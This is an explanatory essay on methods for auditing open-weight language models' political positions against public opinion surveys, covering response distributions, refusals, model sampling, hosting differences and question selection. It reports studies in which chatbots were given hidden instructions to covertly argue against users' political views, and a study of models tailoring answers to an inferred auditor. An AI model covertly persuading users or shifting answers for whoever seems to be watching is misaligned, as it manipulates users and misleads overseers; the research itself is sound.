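# Auditing the political issue positions of open-weight language models against public opinion surveys

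## What does it mean for a language model to have a position on a political issue?

To audit a language model's positions on political issues, researchers ask it survey questions about public policy and compare its answers with people's answers to the same questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran an early large audit of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from two companies 1,498 questions from American polls, a collection they named OpinionQA.

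Many of the models now in use are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output) and run the models on machines they choose. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Their developers do not have to publish the training data or code. Closed models such as GPT and Claude run only on servers that their developers or the developers' partners control.

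### From next-word probabilities to a response distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, expresses this roughly as P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ), where θ is the model's parameters. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or picks the most likely one.

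Developers train language models in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions. In post-training, developers adapt the base model to follow requests, usually with example replies or with human or AI ratings of its output. The result is called an instruction-tuned model, and nearly all public chatbots run on one.

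Post-training can substantially change a model's answers to political questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave the same American policy questions to base and instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The base versions mostly scored near the centre of a scale built from voters' answers, while the instruction-tuned versions scored close to the average strong Democrat.

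A survey item, which is one question with fixed answer options, is a simple way to take such a reading. The researcher types the question and the lettered options, ends with the word "Answer:", and looks up the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Exponentiating them gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers close to zero. Dividing each by the total gives 55%, 45% and almost 0% for the other two. These shares are the model's response distribution on the item.

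If the software always picks the most likely token, this model answers "a great deal" every time, and its answers don't show the 45%. When a service doesn't reveal the probabilities, or a model writes sentences instead of the letter the researcher wanted, researchers can ask the same question many times with random sampling turned on and count the answers.

Asked whether the US federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour, one model may pick "favour". Another may hedge, discussing low-paid workers and small employers without choosing. A third may refuse, perhaps saying that it doesn't take sides in politics. The auditor needs a rule for each case. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked people about this proposal on a five-point agreement scale, though they counted indifference together with opposition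 in their headline figures. An auditor could record a hedge as the middle option on such a scale, but a favour-or-oppose format has no middle option.

Refusals have no natural place on a scale from favour to oppose, so Santurkar and colleagues left them out of the distribution and measured them separately. How often a model refuses also depends heavily on its instructions. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports results from giving the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the version with a conservative instruction on 6%, and the version with a liberal instruction on none.

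### What counts as a position, and what does not

An issue position is the stance a model tends to express on one policy question when asked in a specified way. *IssueBench* (2025), a test built from writing requests, defines a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least 50% of its responses share that stance when the request didn't ask for one. By that definition, every model in the test had a clear stance on at least 70% of the issues. The 50% threshold is a convention, and a higher one would produce fewer positions.

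The definition of a model's position should include how the model is asked, because its answers can change with those conditions. Aldahoul and colleagues describe a model as having a family of response distributions, one for each combination of role, instructions and settings, with no single true distribution underneath. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that changing the prompt changed some positions but not others. Of the models they tested, Grok-3-mini was the most persistent in its positions and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, was the least.

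Sometimes a model has no position to report. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop the base version of Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model, from their comparison because it answered "support" on every item when that option came first and "oppose" on every item when they swapped the order.

None of this requires a model to believe anything. Political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from votes, without access to the legislator's mind, and Aldahoul and colleagues treat models the same way. They also note that the analogy is limited because a model, unlike a person, is under no pressure to reconcile clashing views and has no party or reputation to consider. Any consistency it shows is therefore a by-product of training. Santurkar and colleagues use the phrase "LM opinions" only for brevity, and regard such opinions as reflecting the views of people who helped make the model.

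A position also differs from a factual error. A model that gives the current federal minimum wage as $10 is wrong, as anyone can check. Whether the wage should be $15 depends partly on disputed forecasts about jobs and prices, and partly on how much weight one gives to workers, employers and customers. The distinction is not always clear. The gun question above, for example, is about cause and effect, so evidence is relevant to it.

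Many studies sum a model's answers over a range of issues into one left-right score, which is different from a position on a single issue and loses information. Aldahoul and colleagues reduced 46 policy questions to a single dimension, which captured 32% of the variation in the answers. Every model they placed on it fell on the Democratic side, but the results were less uniform on individual issues. Mistral Large, for example, expressed liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. The score's meaning also depends on the comparison group, since models that looked moderate compared with members of Congress looked like strong Democrats when compared with ordinary voters.

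A model can agree with many proposals without having an ideology. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six models around Sweden's 2026 election, found that on 50 of 107 issues, most of Grok's responses supported the proposition. But the propositions pointed in different political directions, so that count can't be used to place Grok on the left or the right.

Imitating a group is another separate ability. Santurkar and colleagues first measured models' default answers with no added context, then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Democrats. Researchers can also ask models to forecast a group's answers. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), sixteen models read a description of a population and a question, then estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. A model could predict the American split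 on the minimum wage to the percentage point and still answer "favour" every time someone asks it directly.

In practice the two can be hard to separate, because auditors sometimes assign a role to get any answer. Aldahoul and colleagues told their models to pretend to be a US voter, which arguably invites imitation. When they removed the role, the new answers matched the old ones with an average kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. When they asked for answers "as an LLM", several models refused, but those that still answered most items matched their original answers with an average kappa above 0.6. So the role did not create the pattern of answers, though it did affect which models answered.

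### What a survey supplies

Polling organisations employ specialists who choose topics of public interest and word each question carefully, and they have already collected people's answers. For the minimum wage, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans support a $15 federal minimum wage* (2021) reports an April 2021 survey of 5,109 US adults, in which 62% favoured raising it to $15 and 38% opposed the increase. The 62% includes the 40% of all respondents who strongly favoured it.

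The reference population is the surveyed group with which an auditor compares a model. A model that always answers "favour" gives the same answer as most Americans, but its distribution of 100 to 0 is a poor match for the public's 62 to 38. It is much closer to the distribution among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 87% of whom were in favour, and further from that among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 72% of whom were opposed.

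The wording of a survey question determines what position an answer expresses. Of the people who opposed a $15 federal minimum wage in Pew's survey, 71% wanted an increase to some lower figure, and just one in ten Americans overall wanted to stay at $7.25. Answering "oppose" therefore doesn't mean that a model opposes raising the minimum wage. Other items offer more gradations, such as one on legal immigration in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 183* (2026), which has a five-point scale from "increase a lot" to "decrease a lot". In November 2025 the answers split 11%, 18%, 45%, 12% and 13%, in that order, with 1% giving no answer.

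The distribution of human answers also depends on when the survey was taken. The share of Americans who called illegal immigration a very big problem fell from 48% in early 2025 to 36% that November.

Surveys cannot establish which position on an issue is correct. Majority support does not make a policy right, and a model cannot match Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. Santurkar and colleagues present their measure as a way to see whose views a model reflects, and warn developers against simply optimising for it. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar said of the leanings her team had found, "We're not saying whether either is good or bad here."

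### Whether slanted models move their users

People often audit models because they fear that a slanted model will shift its users' views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this under fairly natural conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The replies came from a mix of the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

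Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side. On a yes-or-no version of the question, that is about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

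The gap is partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

Other experiments also show that a chatbot instructed to persuade people can do so once a conversation is under way. Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue against the $15 minimum wage and measured a shift of about 14 points. In a study of 299 Democrats and Republicans, Fisher and colleagues found that participants moved towards the chatbot's slant even when it conflicted with their party's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

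In all of these studies, someone had told the model to take a side. Aldahoul and colleagues tested models with and without such instructions. They picked models that leaned one way on a topic and had 1,523 people talk with them for three minutes per topic. Without instructions to argue, the models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the margin of error ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had preregistered as meaningful. Explicit instructions to argue a side added 10.6 points.

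This weakens the simplest case for auditing. Nobody in that experiment changed their views because of the slant in a model's default answers, though three minutes is a short exposure. A better case for auditing is that it takes little to turn the same model into an advocate. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders who send it the same prompts over time could notice when its replies become more political. To do this, they need a record of the model's earlier answers.

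### What open weights change, and what an auditor has to choose

Open weights make such a record easier to keep. A downloaded model does not change, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat a test on it years later. They can also read the probabilities behind each answer. The developer of a closed model can update or withdraw it, so test results may only describe the model as it was at the time.

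The same openness means that no single company controls the versions people use. Anyone can train the model further, compress it or give it hidden instructions, and companies that host the same model may run it with different software and filters. Velez and colleagues, for example, gave DeepSeek V3.2 hidden instructions that an audit of the original model file would have missed.

An auditor who wants to ask fifty open-weight models about the minimum wage has to choose which models and versions to include, which other issues to cover, and whose survey answers, from which year, to compare with the models' answers. The auditor also has to decide how to ask the questions, how to treat hedges and refusals, which formula to use to turn the gap between two distributions into a score, and how to publish the results. Experiments can help with how to ask, since a researcher can vary the prompt and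 see how the answers change. The choice of issues and of a reference population depends far more on judgement, and an auditor can only state the reasons for it.

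## Which models should be sampled, and what counts as one model?

In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted 2.96 million public models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. An auditor who can test 30 models needs a rule for choosing them. The rule depends on whether the audit should describe the models people download, the models they query through hosted services, or the models developers build on.

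### Downloads, queries and derivatives

These populations do not fully overlap. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. Qwen's lead was larger among derivatives, which are models made from another model, for example by further training. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Qwen and 11% from Llama.

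Query data show a different pattern. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies that host models. In January 2026, DeepSeek models handled 31% of its open-model traffic, and a Xiaomi model released only a month earlier handled 27%. Within a year, Llama's recorded share had fallen from 37% to zero, meaning that no Llama model was among the month's ten most used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter supplied figures.

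The most used models differ from one query sample to another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) studied requests made through the AI Ping service in late 2025. The five most used model families received 87% of the requests in the published sample. DeepSeek V3.2 came second, although its downloads were low for a model of its size. Older models such as Qwen2.5 72B stayed in use after their successors came out.

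Each source is incomplete. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, since a company can download it once and serve it to millions. Most OpenRouter customers don't run models on their own machines, so its data may not represent people who do. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures favour models that have no other hosted service. Derivative counts show which models developers build on, but many derivatives have almost no users.

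Downloads are probably the best starting point for a general audit of open-weight models, since they cover the most models and include private use. The auditor can then add models that rank high in queries or have many derivatives. An audit of what chatbot users see would reasonably start from queries instead.

### Why raw download counts mislead

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including automated requests. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, repeatedly download OPT-125M, a small, old model that few people otherwise use.

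The platform also hosts many models that cannot answer a survey question. One of the most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. Such models help explain why models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads across the whole site, while those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters get the most downloads, a third of the total, and all models under 10 billion make up about three quarters.

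Download counts also skew toward older models. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022.

Longpre and colleagues dealt with these problems in steps. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models. For many of their analyses, they also ignored any download more than a year after a model's release. That removes much of the automated traffic, but it also removes people who still use an old model. To get a sample small enough for detailed study, they took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because many models reappeared from week to week, this gave 2,875 models, with 49.6% of all downloads. (In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models alone, which is probably a misreading of this sample.)

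Lambert and Brand correct for size and age in another way. Their relative adoption metric takes a model's downloads a given number of days after release and divides them by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. A score above 1 means the model had more downloads than the tenth-ranked one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. An auditor can use the metric to spot a popular new model before its total downloads match those of older ones.

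Derivative counts also depend on who is counting. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figure for that month as more than 300,000. Qwen is well ahead of Llama in every count, so the choice of count matters little for deciding which families to include, but it would matter if an auditor used the counts as weights.

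### Famous models and stratified samples

Many studies test whichever models are well known when the work begins. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, chose strong and widely used models and left out Llama 3 and Llama 4 because they trailed their competitors. That makes sense for finding the best tool for a financial analyst, but in a political audit it would exclude Llama, the second most downloaded model family.

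A small convenience sample can also mislead when the auditor compares groups. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often ten models made up academic references. The averages were almost identical for the five open-weight models (41.3%) and the five closed ones (42.3%), but individual open-weight models ranged from 28.9% to 49.4%. The study warns that with five models per group, swapping one or two could have produced a gap between the averages.

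A stratified sample avoids some of the bias of sampling only famous models by dividing the population into groups and drawing models from each. Suppose models under 10 billion parameters favour a $15 minimum wage in 50% of their answers and larger models do so in 90%. A sample of famous large models would give 90%, which is correct for large models but not for the average download. Weighting the two groups by their share of downloads, about 75% and 25%, gives 60%, the average across downloads.

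### An example panel of 30 models

The panel below covers four size classes and five developer countries. Fourteen of its models were among the ten most downloaded in their size class in May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. The others add recent releases, base models, derivatives and countries that selecting by downloads alone would miss.

| Parameters | Instruction-tuned, before 2026 | Instruction-tuned, 2026 | Matching base models | Derivatives |
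|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 billion | Qwen3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3.5 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.2, Apertus 8B | | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Apertus 8B | A 4-bit conversion of Qwen2.5 7B |
| 10–100 billion | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, EXAONE 4.0 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B | | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B |
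| Over 100 billion | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 3 Super, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.3 | | |

Thirteen of the models are Chinese, counting the converted Qwen model, and eleven are American. Three come from Mistral in France, two from Switzerland's public Apertus project and one from LG in South Korea. The sample includes the smaller countries because their governments fund models partly to reduce dependence on foreign ones, and it would be useful to know whether the resulting models differ politically, though one or two per country are too few to settle that.

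Country of origin is also a rough label. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. The panel includes a model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on the output of R1, DeepSeek's own model. The auditor should record both the developer and the parent model.

The four base models let auditors compare the same model before and after instruction tuning, the step that shifted models' answers in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues. All four are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

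Only 14 of the 30 models in the panel have fewer than 10 billion parameters, although such models account for about three quarters of downloads. The panel includes extra large models because they dominate hosted use. Its simple average, which would be 71% in the minimum wage illustration, therefore represents neither downloads nor hosted use. An auditor should report each size class separately and weight the results before making any claim about open-weight models in general.

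The panel also needs a closing date. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases in 29 days of June and July. By September, researchers were testing DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3 (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). Hugging Face estimates that interest in a new model typically lasts about six weeks, so it makes sense to replace the recent models every few months and keep the older ones for continuity.

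### What counts as one model

The name "DeepSeek V4 Flash" covers more than one release, and many companies host it in different ways, so the name alone doesn't identify what an auditor tested. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between the exact released weights, the named variant and the family, and treat a hosted model as a service that also depends on who hosts it and when.

Each entry in an audit of issue positions should specify the exact revision of the weights, the numerical precision, the chat template, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the host and the date. For example, an entry might be the July 31 release of DeepSeek V4 Flash as hosted by Novita, at the precision Novita declares, with high reasoning effort and no system prompt, on a given day. Changing any of these creates a new entry, and the auditor should not assume that the old results still apply.

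Quantisation reduces a model's precision, the number of bits that store each parameter. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 hosted versions (endpoints) of gpt-oss-120b. The six that ran at a lower, 8-bit precision scored 9 percentage points below the others on a mathematics competition. To test whether quantisation also changes answers to political questions, the panel includes a 4-bit copy of a model it already contains. Some quantised files in public collections don't work at all, as *Broken on Arrival* (2026) investigates, so an auditor should first check that a converted model can answer simple questions.

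The chat template is the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The system prompt is text that the host or developer places before the user's message. A host can change either without telling anyone. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites a study called AgentProv, which found that 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the official template, some because the host had inserted a prompt. Parikh looked for inserted prompts by comparing how many input tokens different hosts billed for the same message. One Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed 19 more than other hosts did. When Parikh sent his own system prompt, the difference fell to one token, as expected if his prompt had replaced a default.

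Reasoning settings also vary. Many recent models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. On Parikh's questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints, on 38% at one, and never at the other three. An auditor who leaves this setting at its default may be comparing hosts' defaults as well as models.

### Testing whether a host serves the released model

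*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check a hosted model against the weights its developer released. It uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.

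The measure starts by comparing two answers and counting the positions at which they have the same character. Call this count k. If p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy and q and q′ two answers from the host, the distance is

average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q).

If the host serves the same distribution, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, so the measured distance differs from zero only by chance.

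Suppose a survey question has one-letter answers, and the trusted copy answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the host answers each half the time. The probability that two answers match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if both come from the trusted copy, 0.5 if both come from the host, and 0.5 if one comes from each. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

To test whether such a distance could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77% of attempts.

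Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Some were far off, including the Llama 3 8B that Perplexity served, which was about as distant from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each check cost less than a dollar.

A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest host may choose its own sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are), default system prompt or software. According to Parikh, AgentProv found that when a host adds a prompt, Model Equality Testing wrongly flags the correct model 67% of the time. These flags are false alarms for someone who suspects the host of swapping models, but they are still useful in a political audit because an added prompt could change a model's positions.

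### What hosted models looked like in 2026

Later measurements suggest that hosts usually serve the right model, but the same model's answers still vary from host to host. Parikh asked 96 endpoints for 13 open models one-word questions such as "Name a color", four times each, and compared the answers with records from 94 models. He identified 92 of the 96 as the model the host claimed to serve. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4, and gave its name as Gemma 4 when asked.

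Of the 96 endpoints, 22 answered differently from other hosts of the same model, including 18 that Parikh had identified as the right model. So a host can pass an identity check and still give a different distribution of answers.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found something similar in July with requests for random items such as numbers and colours. He had enough data to compare 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance between hosts was 0.23, compared with 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The largest distance was 0.72, between two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B.

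These studies used trivial questions, and Gao and colleagues used mostly encyclopedia text and code. None of them included policy questions. A model that names a different favourite colour on different hosts may well give the same answer about the minimum wage on each, especially if it puts nearly all its probability on one option. An auditor can check this by applying the same two-sample test to the survey items.

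### Refusals that depend on the host

Refusals are a clearer case of the host changing a result. Spörer asked twenty models financial questions about companies' annual reports. When he sent the questions to Kimi K2.6 through the service of its developer, Moonshot, it refused 20 of them as "high risk". He then sent the same 20 requests through NanoGPT, an intermediary that passed them to the same Moonshot system, and got an answer to each.

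Eight of the refused questions were about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two were about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so the filter seems to have made a mistake.

Kimi K2.6 answered the same questions through NanoGPT, so its refusals on Moonshot's own service can't simply be a property of the weights. A content filter on that service is the likely cause. An auditor would have recorded 20 refusals using only Moonshot's service and none using only NanoGPT. Spörer concludes that refusals should be attributed to the combination of model and route.

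Refusals were rare overall. The final data from 23,736 attempts with Chinese developers' models included only 18, because it used the answered versions for Kimi. But the questions were about revenue and cash flow, and a survey about politics could trigger filters much more often. It helps to record the form each refusal takes. DeepSeek's service, for instance, returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which is different from a model writing that it would rather not discuss a subject.

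### Whether derivatives keep their parent's positions

The limited evidence suggests that an auditor can't test Qwen alone and assume that its more than 150,000 derivatives give the same answers.

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process known as distillation. It then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one about something else. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that DeepSeek's model refused sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, and that the new model did not pick up this behaviour. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that there was. The test covered only one pair of models,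 and CTGT designed the new one for financial reasoning. Distillation on political conversations might produce a different result, as might further training of DeepSeek's own weights.

Bruckner's one-word answers show that a model trained from another model's weights can end up answering very differently from it. Nvidia made Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B from a Llama model, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama's. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base, still answered most like DeepSeek. Heavy post-training can apparently erase the resemblance, though answers about colours and cities are only indirect evidence about politics.

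Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to its parent, which is reasonable for measuring a developer's influence. But it isn't reasonable to assume that a derivative shares its parent's issue positions without testing both models, so the panel includes Llama 3.3 70B and two of its derivatives.

### When to run a model locally

An auditor who wants to describe a model itself should download and run it. This lets the auditor hold the revision, precision, chat template and system prompt fixed. It is also the most dependable way to test base models and small derivatives, which hosting companies may not offer.

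An auditor who wants to know what users of a service see has to test that service, including its filters and hidden prompts. Sometimes auditors also have to use a hosted service because they can't afford the hardware to run the model themselves. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which take up more than 1.3 terabytes of memory at 16-bit precision.

When testing a hosted model, the auditor should choose the host rather than let a service like OpenRouter pick one for each request. Parikh used automatic routing to collect his reference data for Mistral Small 3.2, and he estimated that 17% of the answers came from an endpoint that didn't match the model's other hosts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used a better procedure, which was to fix the host for each run, turn off automatic switching, use two hosts per model, and check afterwards that the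 recorded host was always the chosen one.

For the example panel, this would mean running the 23 models with up to 70 billion parameters locally and testing each of the seven largest through two fixed hosts. Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b could be tested both ways to see how much the host changes the survey answers. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle to the hosted testing, since Parikh's 36,918 calls cost $7.20.

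## Which issues and questions should be asked?

The questions an auditor picks can change how partisan a model looks. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 1,540 items from Pew surveys to six models, including the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the model, 57% to 63% of the answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. On the 293 items that divided the two parties most, the range was 75% to 82%.

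Both results are correct but describe different sets of questions. A model that is closer to Democrats on 60% of all items and 78% of the most partisan ones must be closer to them on about 56% of the other 1,247. Many of those items barely divide the parties, so being slightly closer to one party on them means little.

### Sampling from a defined domain

The choice of statements also affects the results of voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match voters with parties. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) studied a Belgian application whose builders had cut a list of 50 statements to 36. They tried 500,000 of the roughly 938 billion possible selections on the answers of 1,000 Belgians and found that the share of people matched with each party varied substantially. They also cite a comparison of two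 Dutch applications in 2006, in which one recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of a sample of citizens and the other recommended it to 12% of the same sample.

Some of this variation is predictable. According to *A perfect match?* (2014), a questionnaire with more statements about classic left-right disputes matches more left-wing and right-wing voters with parties on their own side. It also favours parties with more extreme positions.

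An auditor should define the domain before choosing questions, because otherwise it isn't clear what set of issues a result such as "left-leaning on 60% of questions" describes. One possible domain is policies that the US federal government could adopt within two years and that have both substantial public support and substantial public opposition. The questions are then a sample from that domain, and other people can judge how well they cover it.

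### Four sources of issues

Opinion surveys are the most convenient source of questions because they come with the public's answers. But they over-represent subjects that interest pollsters and their funders, and they leave out disputes too new or too technical for a national poll. They also include many questions that are not about policy, such as those about people's habits and experiences. Only 19% of the Pew items that Törnberg and Schimmel used had a partisan gap above 0.2, the threshold for their most partisan group.

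Voting advice applications concentrate on current political disputes. In *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave examined 954 statements from 26 applications in nine countries. The statements covered a wide range of subjects, with about 10% on public finances and taxes. Several builders had a rule of dropping any statement on which all parties agreed.

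For Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, 20 to 25 young voters draft 80 to 100 statements with help from experts, according to *In use millions of times*, an account by its design agency, 3pc. The parties answer them, and the final selection favours statements that are important, varied and disputed between parties. The version for the February 2025 election had 38 statements, according to *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025), the announcement by bpb, the federal agency that runs it. This selection process leaves out issues on which the parties agree but voters don't. It also supplies only the parties' answers, so an audit would still need a survey of the public.

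Political scientists have also built codebooks for classifying policy. The Comparative Agendas Project sorts government activity into topics, the Manifesto Project codes the contents of election manifestos, and the Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks experts where European parties stand. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) drew on all three to create 450 policy dilemmas, 15 for each of 30 subdomains. Codebooks are good for finding topics that a set of questions misses, but they over-represent what governments and parties work on and contain no ready-made survey questions. Using one also doesn't guarantee full coverage. The study's five main domains were economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, with none devoted to abortion, crime or immigration.

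The fourth source is what people ask chatbots about. *IssueBench* took its 212 issues from this source. It is the closest to actual use, but it over-represents frequent users and leaves out issues that matter to people who don't discuss them with a chatbot. Like codebooks, it provides no answers from the public to compare with a model's.

These sources work best together. Codebooks can supply the list of topics, surveys and voting advice applications can supply the questions, and user conversations can show whether an important topic is missing.

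### Directional balance

The Political Compass Test asks people to rate 62 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Törnberg and Schimmel judged that agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of them, the left-wing answer to 20, and neither for the other six. They count mild agreement as one point and strong agreement as two, positive for right-wing answers and negative for left-wing ones. Someone who mildly agrees with every statement therefore scores (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26 on a scale from −2 to +2, which is slightly right-wing even though their answers contradict one another.

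The test's official scoring is not public, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to its website and worked out the weights from the results (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026). They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, and agreeing moves it left on half of them and right on the other half. Another 43 affect the social score, and agreeing moves it one way on 31 of them and the other way on 12. A model that gives the same answer to every statement would have 72% of its social answers pointing in one direction.

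The last statement, on monopolies, affects neither score. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports one item with no weight. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the monopoly statement as left-wing and "Astrology accurately explains many things" as non-political, but the astrology statement does affect the official score. Auditors who code items by hand should therefore check their coding against how people on the left and right answer.

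Balance matters because respondents can favour an answer regardless of the question. People tend to agree with statements, by around 10% on one estimate, and Törnberg and Schimmel report that models do too. But in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that five models, four of them open-weight, leaned towards "no" in English. When he turned a neutral choice between two options into a yes-or-no question, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five still leaned towards "no" when he asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. His questions were about legal texts, and there was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Because the direction of the bias may differ between models, an auditor can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

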